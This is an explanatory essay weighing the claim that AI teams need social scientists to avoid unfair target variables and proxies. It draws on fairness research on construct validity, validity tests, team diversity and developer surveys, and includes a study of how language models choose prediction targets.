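# Social-science expertise in the teams that build AI systems

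## The claim, and how an AI system gets its variables

Schools, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make predictions about people, such as which students will fail a course or which patients will need extra care. Most such systems rest on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. Someone must first choose which records the program learns from and which quantity in them it learns to predict. Critics say the people making these choices are nearly always trained in computer science and little else. They argue that such developers do not see how their design choices will affect the people in the data, and that they prefer what is easy to compute to what is just. In *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, Fenu, Galici and Marras (2022) heard this criticism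 from researchers who build AI for education, along with the two usual remedies, equity training for developers and teams that include social scientists.

Social-science expertise means training in the methods and findings of fields that study people and institutions, such as sociology, anthropology, psychology, political science, economics and social work. Computational convenience means choosing data, variables or goals because they are available or easy to process or predict. Equity means fair treatment and fair results for social groups, including those that start from a disadvantage, but people disagree about what that requires. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict, and they argue that recent disputes over its definition are really disputes about values. Anyone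 who accuses a team of putting convenience before equity is therefore assuming an understanding of equity that the team may not share.

### Three claims in one

The criticism combines three claims that researchers can test separately. The blind-spot claim is that technically trained teams overlook social consequences. The convenience claim is that when ease and equity conflict, these teams choose ease. The remedy claim is that adding social scientists, or teaching developers about equity, changes the result.

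Each can be true without the others. A developer who doesn't know that a variable disadvantages some group has a blind spot, but she hasn't put convenience first, because she saw no conflict. If another developer knows about the problem but uses the variable anyway because better data would take a year to collect, he has no blind spot, and a course on equity might teach him little. The remedy could fail even when both failings are real, for instance if a client fixed the system's goal before the team met. It could also succeed when neither failing is present, if developers already see the problem and want to act on it but lack a colleague with the standing to raise it.

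### From a broad aim to a trained model

Problem formulation is the work of turning a broad aim into a task that a model can learn. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants to hire good salespeople. Databases don't record "good" directly. The employer might care whether applicants are personable, but that is hard to specify and measure. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so the hiring problem becomes one of predicting sales.

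Sometimes the aim itself is contentious. Passi and Barocas also discuss how American universities predict the smallest discount that will attract each applicant. A university can split one $20,000 scholarship for a poor student into four smaller ones for richer students who will pay the rest of the tuition, and come out $240,000 ahead over four years. A better algorithm or cleaner data would only make this practice more effective.

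The people who build a model often don't settle such questions. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, point out that state governments tend to hire outside firms to develop models of reoffending but decide in-house what the models are for. A sociologist who joined the outside firm would arrive too late to influence that decision.

The team then needs a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. An organisation usually cares about a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as health need, student ability or race as a social category. The team therefore has to find a proxy, something recorded that can stand in for the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Income correctly ranks a chief executive above a barista, but it understates the status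 of an artist with a small income and a large fortune. Construct validity is how well a variable measures the construct it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as always a matter of degree, and people establish it by argument and by several kinds of test.

They also write that stating and testing the assumptions that connect a construct to its proxy is basic to the quantitative social sciences and largely missing from computer science. This is the most specific form of the blind-spot claim, but it is the judgement of two researchers who know both fields rather than a measurement. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, observe that measurement theory assumes an analyst who first defines the construct, then designs a test for it, and then collects data. Data scientists mostly inherit records that someone else made for another purpose. The apparent difference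 in training may therefore be partly a difference in circumstances, and a psychologist given the same records might do no better.

When the target is a category, somebody also has to decide what belongs in it. People roughly agree on what counts as spam, but less on what counts as a good employee. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical city where poorer people live far from the centre and travel further to work. An employer there who defined good employees as those who are rarely late would rate poorer staff lower because of their commute, regardless of the quality of their work.

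Features are the recorded quantities that a model uses as input. Choosing them means deciding which facts about a person are relevant and which are off limits, and these decisions vary by field. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) contrasts hiring, where the law forbids employers to weigh gender or ethnicity, with medicine, where both can matter for interpreting a patient's symptoms. A list of features can also omit something important or include a quantity that is noisier for one group than for another.

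The method of collecting data affects who is in the records. A smartphone app, for example, will reach fewer old and poor people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers have used to train many image-recognition systems, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that a model trained on ImageNet did worse on photographs of bridegrooms from Pakistan and India than on those of Western bridegrooms. The entries themselves can also be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Unlike random errors, these do not cancel out in a large enough sample.

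Many records are human judgements, such as a label marking a comment as toxic or a grade on an essay. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each such label as a measurement that depends on the thing judged, the setting, and the person judging, including their social position. If so, choosing annotators also means choosing whose sense of "toxic" the model will learn.

In training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the target variable in the records. The team again decides how to measure closeness. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that the criteria data scientists value, such as predictive power, are too vague to use until someone specifies them, and that the specifications can differ radically. For example, a model meant to identify struggling students can miss one who needs help or flag one who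 does not. Treating these errors as equally bad is a judgment about schooling, even when the software does so by default.

Finally, developers evaluate the model by checking how often its predictions agree with records they held back from training, called test data. This is a sound way to find out whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples, but it relies on the records, which were themselves in doubt.

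### A perfect score on an incomplete record

An invented example shows how much can go wrong at that point. A school wants to offer tutoring to the students who need it. In each of two groups, A and B, 20 students need tutoring. The school has no record of who needs it, only of who asked for help. Among the students who needed tutoring, 18 in group A asked, but only 9 in group B did. Nobody else asked. Suppose the developers choose "asked for help" as their target variable and produce a model that predicts it perfectly.

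| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who need tutoring | 20 | 20 |
| Students who asked for help | 18 | 9 |
| Students the model selects | 18 | 9 |
| Needy students the model misses | 2 | 11 |

The model finds 90% of the needy students in group A and 45% in group B, but it scores 100% on the test data. A developer who compared error rates between the groups to check fairness would find no errors in either, because the comparison uses the same record. Passi and Barocas make the general point that when training and test data share a flaw, developers cannot know when the model is wrong. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) similarly concludes that fairness checks become unreliable when the labels behind them contain errors.

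Collecting more data of the same kind would not help the school. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that often fails on women, and it improves when she adds many more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women highly. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings of candidates and those ratings are biased. The school has the same kind of problem. Ten more years of requests for help would still not show group B's need for help, because group B does not ask for it.

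The harm can be greater when the model predicts the record imperfectly. Suppose it can recognise which students are in need but not which of them will ask. In group A, 18 of the 20 needy students have a "yes" in the record, so the model scores best by predicting yes for all 20. In group B, only 9 of the 20 asked, so it scores best by predicting no for all 20, and the whole group goes without tutoring. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) formally describes this tipping point for data in which some true positives in one group are labelled negative. Once these false negatives outnumber the remaining positives in a region of the data, the model that is most accurate on the biased record rejects everyone in that region. In this case, comparing error rates would reveal a problem, because the model would miss all 9 students in group B who asked.

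No analysis of the record alone could have shown the developers that something was wrong. It contained 18 requests in one group and 9 in the other, and it would look the same whether group B needed less help or needed the same help and asked for it less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two assumptions that people bring to such a gap. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect the underlying construct fairly and the difference is real. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the construct and the gap may come from measurement.

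Information from outside the record can show whether a proxy measures the intended construct. Social scientists have many checks for construct validity, and Jacobs and Wallach adapt several of them for computing. One is to compare the proxy with an independent measure of the same construct. The school could give a short diagnostic test to a sample of students and see whether those who asked for help were the ones who did badly. Another is to check whether the proxy tracks something it should not, such as confidence in dealing with teachers. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this second check to the finished model, testing its predictions against something the developers have ruled out as a target, which might be a different outcome or a trait such as gender.

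Statistical methods can also help repair the estimates. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, model the true outcome and the proxy separately and specify how one gives rise to the other. Their method improves accuracy and helps with fairness when the analyst knows a lot about the measurement process. When the analyst knows little, it shows how far the predictions depend on guesses. For the school, the analyst might need to know, for example, that students in group B ask about half as often as other students with the same level of need. A sociologist of education might know this, but so might a longtime teacher there or a programmer who didn't ask for help as a student. It seems to me beyond dispute that the team needs knowledge of the setting in a case like this, but that doesn't show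 that the knowledge has to come with a social-science degree.

### When an AI model chooses the target

Suppose the school predicts failing grades instead of requests for help. Some students in past years passed because they received tutoring, and in the data they look like students who were never at risk. A model trained on those grades would steer tutoring away from students who benefit from it.

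Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. In their notation X stands for a person's features, Y for the recorded outcome, T for the past decision (1 if the person received the intervention, 0 if not) and Y(0) for the outcome the person would have had without it. The school needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without tutoring for students with given features. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the school happened to do. One remedy is to train only on students who had no tutoring, since

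E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The equation holds if, among students with the same features, those who were tutored were not already more likely to fail or to pass than the others, and if every such group includes some students who were not tutored.

Zhang and Coston tested whether large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots and coding agents, write code that avoids this problem without being told about it. Analysts now use such models to write their prediction code, and tend to defer to them. In a study they cite by the AI company Anthropic, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure their AI agent favoured, although the experimenters had assigned that preference at random. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for code in three settings, with 30 requests per model for each version of the prompt. Given only a general description of the task and the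 data, the five newest models wrote code that fitted the intended target in 2% of responses on health care, 23% on child welfare and 78% on a job-training programme. The job-training data are famous in research on cause and effect, which may explain the last figure. When the prompt also explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the same five models wrote code that fitted the target in 448 of 450 responses, without any statistical instruction.

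So the models already had the technique, and a few sentences about how the institution works were enough to make them use it. That fits the view that knowledge of the setting is what is scarce, though the added sentences contained no social theory. In 57% of the newest models' child-welfare responses without the added description, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. This is closer to what the convenience claim alleges of people than to an oversight, although the prompt had told the models to predict the recorded column. The experiment also did not test the choice of proxies. In the health setting, the models predicted cost, a poor stand-in for health need, because the task told them to.

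### Disciplinary and demographic diversity

Advocates of broader teams often speak of "diversity", which can mean disciplinary diversity, a mix of fields of training, or demographic diversity, a mix of social groups, for example by gender or ethnicity. A team can have either without the other. For example, a team of women and men from four continents may consist entirely of computer scientists. The criticism at issue concerns disciplinary diversity, but much of the evidence people cite for it concerns demographic diversity.

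Fazelpour and De-Arteaga explain why the substitution is risky. They describe two ways a demographic mix can improve a group's work. First, people from different backgrounds may know different things, which helps on complex tasks. Here the demographic mix matters only as far as it brings different knowledge. The second way does not depend on knowledge. Members of a socially uniform group tend to assume that everyone already knows what they know, and they feel pressure to agree, while members of a mixed group share more information and examine it more critically. Hiring an anthropologist would plausibly help in the first way, but would do little in the second if the anthropologist were socially similar to the rest of the team. The pooled evidence on demographic mix and team performance is uneven, running from positive to slightly negative depending on the task and on how power is distributed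 in the team.

A recent study shows how easy it is to conflate social diversity with disciplinary expertise. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. They distinguish social diversity from "informational" diversity, which includes education and professional experience, but credit diverse teams with a wider range of disciplinary expertise, among other benefits. Their table of participants lists gender, ethnicity, disability, job role and level of degree, but not field of study. They do not report whether any of the participants, who were data scientists, designers, testers, programmers, researchers and one manager, had studied a social science. One participant recalled that a deaf colleague's presence had led the team to rethink how users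 would interact with the product. This is a good argument for having deaf colleagues, but the interviews do not address whether a hearing sociologist would have prompted the same rethink.

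## Arguments for and against the claim

The best-known argument that technical training blinds people to social consequences concerns abstraction, which means ignoring the particulars of a problem so that one method can solve many problems. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) write in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that students in a typical computing course learn on the first day to describe a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and to leave out the rest. Fairness, however, is a property of whole institutions such as courts and employers, and software is only one part of an institution. People with this training will therefore tend to leave out things that determine whether a system is fair.

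### Five ways to lose the context

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that follow from this habit. Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant released before trial will return to court.

The framing trap is the mistake of testing only the software for fairness when a person makes the decision. Judges, for example, treat software's scores for defendants as advice and sometimes ignore them. Suppose the software recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation in the first group but overrule a quarter of the release recommendations in the second, they release 60 defendants per 100 in the first group and only 45 in the second. A developer who tested only the recommendations would find no difference between the groups.

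Programmers also value code that works anywhere, and the same algorithm can sort borrowers, defendants or job applicants. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap, because assumptions that hold in one court may fail in another. They compare it to the failure of French light bulbs and generators in West Africa, which the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

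Developers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Several reasonable definitions conflict, and developers cannot choose between them on mathematical grounds alone. An employer who interviews an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour, whereas a court that wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk keeps someone in jail, so employers and courts may have good reason to worry about different errors. Fairness can also depend on the reason for a decision, not only its outcome. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, and a formula based only on who lost a job cannot distinguish the two cases.

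The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people change their behaviour when software is introduced. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous. At sentencing, a dangerousness score may distract them from rehabilitation, one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be software. A government that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release non-violent defendants by default, without any predictions.

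The premise about fairness is well supported, since the judges in the example above show that equal recommendations do not guarantee equal treatment. The premise about training is weaker, because it describes a course and a professional culture without comparing computer scientists with anyone else. Every profession that builds models leaves things out. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and they advise developers to draw the boundary around at least one social element as well as a technical one, not around everything. The blind-spot claim also requires that computing leaves out the wrong things more often than other fields do, and they offer no evidence for that.

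An older version of the argument draws on personal experience. Philip Agre took his doctorate at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and later became a social scientist. Joho the Blog's *Agre on minds and hands* (2014) quotes his view that computer scientists would rather get something "precise and wrong than vague and right". Agre recalled that as a student he could read work from non-technical fields only as if it described mechanisms, and needed years to learn to read it any other way. He describes this blind spot first-hand, but his account is one man's memory of a field that then relied mostly on hand-written rules, and he overcame the problem himself, partly by seeking out AI's critics. Northeastern University Library's *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* quotes his proposed remedy, a "split identity" with one foot in design and the other in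 critique, which is more a plan for educating developers than for hiring sociologists.

Critics may also underestimate what technical people already know. Selbst and colleagues, some of whom are computer scientists, concede that many researchers working on fairness in machine learning know that mathematical definitions of fairness leave out much of the concept. They reply that the field still hasn't appreciated how central the missing parts are. That may be right, but it changes the criticism. If a developer knows what a formula leaves out and uses it anyway, something other than ignorance has to explain her choice.

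### Deadlines, clients and careers

Working conditions, rather than a lack of social-science training, may explain why teams choose convenient variables. If a team has six weeks and a single dataset from the client, and its members win promotion by raising an accuracy score, they will probably choose convenient variables whatever they studied. A sociologist in the same job would feel the same pressures. Selbst and colleagues themselves point out that developers often settle on data and labels through "accidents of opportunity and access to data", and that academics in computing need to publish new algorithms.

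In one Dutch case, context was left out of the requirements before any developer had started work. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines the call for bids that UWV, the Dutch public employment agency, issued for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. Six of its 17 documents dealt with what the system had to do. The agency wrote in detail about privacy and security, but it set no standard for the quality of the matches, did not ask how well the system would work for different groups, gave jobseekers no way to complain and did not mention discrimination law. Caseworkers could suggest corrections, but nothing guaranteed that they would see why the system had made a match. A supplier could have met every requirement with a system that gave worse recommendations to women or older people.

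The case is limited as evidence because nobody had built the system yet, UWV may handle complaints elsewhere, and the law binds a supplier whether or not a contract mentions it. De Troya and colleagues also don't report what the people who wrote the documents had studied. But a firm with many sociologists on staff would still have been bidding for the same contract.

Defenders of the training explanation can answer that training and incentives are hard to separate, because a profession's education forms its idea of good work, and its journals and managers then reward work of that kind. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, go further and trace harmful uses of machine learning on people, such as false claims about the biology of sexuality, primarily to missing or misused social theory. Defenders of the incentive explanation would dispute that this is the primary cause. The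 two explanations do make different predictions. If training matters most, teams with the same client and deadline should choose different variables depending on their members' fields. If incentives matter most, the same team should choose different variables when the client gives it more time or a different goal.

### Tests of what a variable measures

The argument from measurement builds on Jacobs and Wallach's contrast between computing and the quantitative social sciences. If social scientists learn to check whether proxies measure what they are meant to measure, and developers seldom learn this, a team without social-science expertise will accept some proxies it should have rejected.

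Jacobs and Wallach list several kinds of validity that such a team could test for. The invented school that wants to find students who need tutoring can illustrate the four that matter most here.

Content validity is how well a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. The school might ask experienced teachers what it means for a student to need tutoring. If they mention students who don't realise they are behind, a count of requests for help would miss those students, because they never ask.

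Comparing help requests against diagnostic test results checks convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct. To check discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not capture something else, one can ask whether the requests merely reflect confidence.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the measure. If the school gives extra staff to departments with many requests, teachers have a reason to encourage requests, and the count stops reflecting need. Selbst and colleagues give a real example in COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It relies partly on a questionnaire that asks how many of the defendant's friends have been arrested, and anyone who guesses the purpose of the question has a reason to lie. Specialists in measurement have long disputed whether consequences are part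 of validity or a separate matter, so a developer who consults them might get conflicting advice.

These checks can catch errors that a good accuracy score hides. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, discuss researchers who use language software to measure ideas such as novelty or creativity. The software turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the researchers treat the distance between two embeddings as the novelty of one document relative to the other. Suppose, generously, that part of each embedding (c) records only the document's ideas and the rest (z) records its topic, style and length. For documents i and j, the squared distance between the full embeddings is then

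‖c_i − c_j‖² + ‖z_i − z_j‖².

A large total may mean that the ideas differ or only that the jargon does, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. Li and colleagues add that software learning from text alone is not guaranteed to separate the two. They recommend, among other checks, that independent experts examine the highest- and lowest-scoring documents to work out what drives the scores.

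All this is a good case for knowing the methods. It is less clearly a case for employing social scientists, since a programmer can learn methods from a book or run them as software, as a recent paper makes possible for one of them.

### A statistical test of discriminant validity

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the statistician Amanda Coston proposes a five-step test of whether a model predicts its intended target better than one it must not predict. One example is a model for law-school admissions. No record directly measures success at law school, so the analyst picks three acceptable stand-ins: first-year grades, final grades, and passing the bar exam. The forbidden target is race, which the data record only as white or non-white.

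1. For each of the four outcomes, fit a separate curve that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome, using records set aside for the purpose. This is necessary because the developers trained the model on one outcome only, and its raw score is not a probability of the others.
2. For each applicant and each outcome, calculate a loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to what really happened. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true result. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and if p is 0.5 it is about 0.69.
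3. Rank each applicant's four losses from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest), and note the rank of race.
4. Average that rank over all applicants. If the model predicted all four outcomes equally well, the average would be about 2.5. The analyst hopes for a higher figure, which would mean that the model is worse at predicting race than at predicting success.
5. Check whether chance could explain a high average. Shuffle the four losses within each applicant B times and count the shuffles, k, in which the average rank of race is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), and the model passes if this falls below a threshold such as 0.05.

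When there is only one acceptable outcome, the analyst subtracts, for each person, the loss for that outcome from the loss for the forbidden target, then tests whether the differences tend to be above zero. An analyst who tests several models or forbidden targets must use stricter thresholds, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

The model must be shown to predict the acceptable outcomes better. Passing the test is evidence that it does, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

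Coston applied the test to a simple model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. Coston had trained a second model with a technique meant to remove information about race, and it also failed.

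The results for race should be read with care because 93% of the students in the data are white. Step 1 would turn a score containing no information into a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median first-year grades for every student. For a white student, the loss would be about 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. The score would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicts grades for 93% of students, and it would fail the test. Coston presents step 1 as a way to stop such unequal proportions from distorting the comparison, but by this arithmetic the step allows that distortion. Both models appeared to pass for race when Coston left the step out.

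A statistic that does not depend on the proportions also supports the verdict on the simple model. Given a random white student and a random non-white student, the model would score the white student higher 89% of the time. It would score a random student with above-median first-year grades higher than one without only 63% of the time. The second model's failure is harder to interpret. Its scores correlated less with race (0.10, against 0.39 for the simple model) than with first-year grades (0.16). It may have failed mainly because nearly everyone in the data is white.

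Coston also tested COMPAS scores, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The scores failed when the forbidden target was being under 25, and narrowly failed when it was being Black (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). The test does not address convergent validity, which here means whether re-arrest is a good proxy for crime. Even a clear pass would have left that in doubt, because the police are more likely to arrest members of some groups for the same conduct.

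A data scientist can now run a program based on a psychological idea from the 1950s without having read any psychology. But someone with some understanding of law schools still has to decide that race is a forbidden target, or that passing the bar exam is an acceptable sign of success at law school. If a model keeps failing, Coston advises developers to reconsider the problem they set it, and warns them against adjusting the model until it passes.

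### How a mixed team could reason better

Other advocates rely more on how groups think than on any particular method. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that differences in knowledge help a team only if the task is hard enough that no single person would do it best and the members' strengths complement each other. The task must also leave them room to use those strengths, which it doesn't when the steps are fixed in advance.

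This argument is more useful than a general call for diversity because it implies that a social scientist should help choose what a model predicts. That task is open-ended and draws on several kinds of knowledge, unlike adjusting a model after someone else has fixed the target and the features. For the same reason, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw little from an experiment with about 400 engineers that found no link between the engineers' demographic group and the bias in their predictions. Each engineer worked alone on a task that the experimenters had already defined.

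The fuller and more critical discussion expected of mixed groups also requires members to deliberate together, and it works better where power is fairly equal and the organisation's leaders support those in the minority. In one set of experiments, mixed groups solved problems more accurately but felt less comfortable and less certain, so a manager who judges teams by how smoothly their meetings go might break up the more accurate one. Mixed groups can also be slower to agree, which is a problem for a team with a deadline.

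Speaking up also doesn't guarantee influence. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite Hofstra and colleagues' analysis of three decades of American doctoral theses, which found that students from under-represented groups were more likely to produce novel work, but that their novel contributions were less likely to earn them academic posts. A lone anthropologist among twenty engineers might have a similar experience, though this is an analogy, since the evidence concerns social groups rather than fields of study.

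Advocates also need to say which mix of disciplines they want. A common measure of diversity, Blau's index, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each group, which equals the chance that two random draws from the team come from different groups. A team of six computer scientists, two psychologists and two economists scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. If six sociologists replaced the computer scientists, the score would still be 0.56. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga make the same objection to measures of ethnic balance, because these ignore which group has historically held power. Critics of AI teams complain that a particular kind of knowledge is missing, which an index of variety cannot detect.

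### Which social scientists, and whose idea of justice

Sloane and Moss (2019), in *AI's social sciences deficit*, argue that engineers should draw on the full range of social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods such as interviews and long observation. They observe that AI can worsen inequality and discrimination, and that technologists have begun turning to social scientists for help. But according to the passage in Experientia's piece of the same title, they think it misguided to frame social issues only quantitatively, as things to measure in the laboratory or consider in thought experiments.

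In the school example, counting requests cannot explain why students in group B rarely ask for help, but an interviewer might learn in an afternoon that many of them work during the help desk's opening hours. Still, a two-page comment piece can do little more than make the remedy claim plausible.

In the same year, the AI company OpenAI also published an essay calling for social scientists, but for a different kind of work. The extract in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* explains that much of the uncertainty about aligning AI with human values concerns people's rationality, emotions and biases, and that only experiments can resolve it. Both appeals could be right about their own problem. But a company that sets out only to "hire a social scientist" might get an experimental psychologist or an ethnographer, and the two might not accept each other's evidence. Nelson (2026) argues in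 *Field Theory* that AI tools may also transform or upend how social scientists investigate, which could change the difference between the professions.

Disagreement about justice is a bigger problem for the remedy than disagreement about method. A sociologist can discover that requests for help understate group B's need, but she cannot determine from her training whether the school should give tutoring to the neediest students, to those who would gain most from it, or in equal numbers to each group. Some social scientists may also not want to promote equity. For example, the universities that predict the smallest discount each applicant will accept are practising what economists call price discrimination, and an economist on the team might well have made the practice more profitable.

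Some social scientists may have strong political views and bring them to work. Selbst and colleagues warn that writing a contested idea of fairness into code means taking sides, and that researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" by favouring the groups they happen to have access to. They are addressing technical researchers, but the warning applies equally to a sociologist whose colleagues don't know enough to challenge her. The usual reply is that a team without social scientists is not neutral either, because its default settings also favour somebody. That is true, and it is a good reason to bring these choices into the open, but a weaker reason to transfer them from one profession to another. In the courtroom example, Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers make their value judgements visible and that defence lawyers have a formal way to contest a score before the judge.

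### What the people in the data know

If developers don't know about the lives of the people in their records, the obvious step is to ask those people. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on standpoint theory, a school of philosophy which holds that members of marginalised groups sometimes understand an institution better than the people it serves well. Its defenders think people gain this knowledge by engaging with the issue, not automatically by belonging to a group, and that research is needed to find out whether they have an advantage in a given case.

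When hate speech is being labelled, the people an insult targets may recognise it when most others miss it. In Spanish, offensive words vary so much between countries that someone from the right region may judge them better than any expert. For software that advises students on which courses to take, experienced counsellors and student advocates are well placed to notice that counsellors also reassure anxious students, which a prediction cannot do. That reassurance may matter most to students who are the first in their family to attend university. But reading abuse all day to label it is bad for annotators' mental health, and it may be worse for those whom the abuse is about.

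Social scientists can reasonably answer that a student in group B knows why she never asked for help, but not how many others needed it or whether their reasons were the same. Finding that out takes a sample and well-designed questions. Developers who would not listen to a student may also listen to a social scientist, although she may misreport what the students told her or end up speaking in their place. Selbst and colleagues mention advocacy organisations, social scientists and the affected people as possible partners, without ranking them. The school could begin by asking twenty students in group B why they stay away, which would be quicker than hiring anyone. To estimate how many students in need its records miss, it would still need someone who knows how to run a survey.

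## What experts and developers say in surveys and interviews

Some of the people who build AI for education think their field lacks social-science expertise. In late 2021, Fenu and colleagues emailed a survey about fairness to 2,175 authors who had published in that year's proceedings of eight educational technology conferences or in special issues of a journal. Of these, 136 (6%) completed at least one section beyond the background questions, and 28 gave half-hour interviews.

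Several respondents said that the technical people who design these systems often lack the training to understand their social and cultural implications. According to Fenu and colleagues, this "might lead" them to prefer "computational expediency over considerations of social justice". This is the researchers' own summary, and they quote no participant who said it and describe no project in which it happened. The call for equity training rests on one quoted participant. Several respondents also said that most models come from a "single mindset", generally that of computer science. Fenu and colleagues add that social scientists could help teams understand "why and when the variables to be collected are valid".

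Readers can't tell from the paper how many people "several" means. The questions were open-ended, so a respondent who didn't mention social science may have agreed, disagreed or been thinking about something else. The low response rate makes even a rough estimate unreliable. Suppose that 20% of the 2,175 authors (435 people) worried about a lack of social-science training, and that a fifth of them (87) replied because the subject mattered to them. If only 49 of the other 1,740 authors replied, the worried authors would make up 64% of the 136 respondents. The true share could just as well be higher than the replies suggest, if the most worried authors were too tired of surveys to reply.

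The respondents' remarks about particular variables are more informative. One said that gender may improve a model's accuracy only because it encodes something else, such as prior experience. Another said that ethnicity does not always directly cause differences in how students use educational software, and that the cause may be experiences that correlate with it, such as feeling uncomfortable in class because of discrimination. A third complained that many studies ignore students' socioeconomic circumstances. These are concerns about construct validity, raised by a group who mostly have experience developing AI and are fairly new to thinking about fairness. Some developers evidently see the problem, though people who answer a survey on fairness probably see it more often than those who don't.

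Survey respondents can report what their colleagues studied and which subjects never come up in meetings, but even unanimous answers could not show that a team's training had caused a harm. To find out whether a sociologist would have chosen different variables, researchers have to compare teams or at least follow particular decisions. Some have done this by interviewing data scientists about how they build target variables and by interviewing teams that already include social scientists.

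### What product teams said in 2018, and what has changed

Commercial developers had described similar problems a few years earlier. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Most interviewees said their teams had no process for collecting balanced or representative data. A data scientist who worked on mentoring software said there wasn't really a thought process about which data to use: "If it is available to us, we ingest it."

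Other interviewees knew what data they lacked but not how to get it. An engineer working on automated essay scoring said the model needed examples of African American students with high marks, which were very rare in the data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from without paying people to score every essay. A social scientist trained in sampling could have helped with that, but it is less clear that one could have helped the developer of an image-captioning system that misidentified celebrities from some countries. Nobody on the team knew what these celebrities looked like, so the team couldn't pick out more pictures of them. Holstein and colleagues conclude that for products sold worldwide, recruiting more diverse teams may help but will not be enough.

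Sometimes a team cannot collect the data it needs. Companies that make software for American schools often can't record individual students' demographics because privacy law or district policy forbids it. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable.

The survey also partly supports the view that incentives matter. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% answered "not at all", and most interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products the press had criticised for bias, and they warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. If so, even developers who already cared about fairness ran into these obstacles.

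Many of these earlier findings are now out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it. Participants in more recent studies usually had. Research from 2024 and 2025 describes teams that look for bias in training data and consider sensitive attributes while formulating the problem. Passi and Barocas had earlier seen developers neglect fairness at that stage. User researchers, who study how people use a product, also increasingly contribute to fairness tests.

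Some of the better evidence for this change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Oldfield and colleagues compared their own 2024 survey with the one from 2018 and found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important, though the two samples differed. Training has improved less. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often still lack the knowledge and organisational support to act on their concerns. The blind-spot claim therefore needs updating, because developers are now more likely to know that a fairness problem might exist, though many still don't know how to find or fix it.

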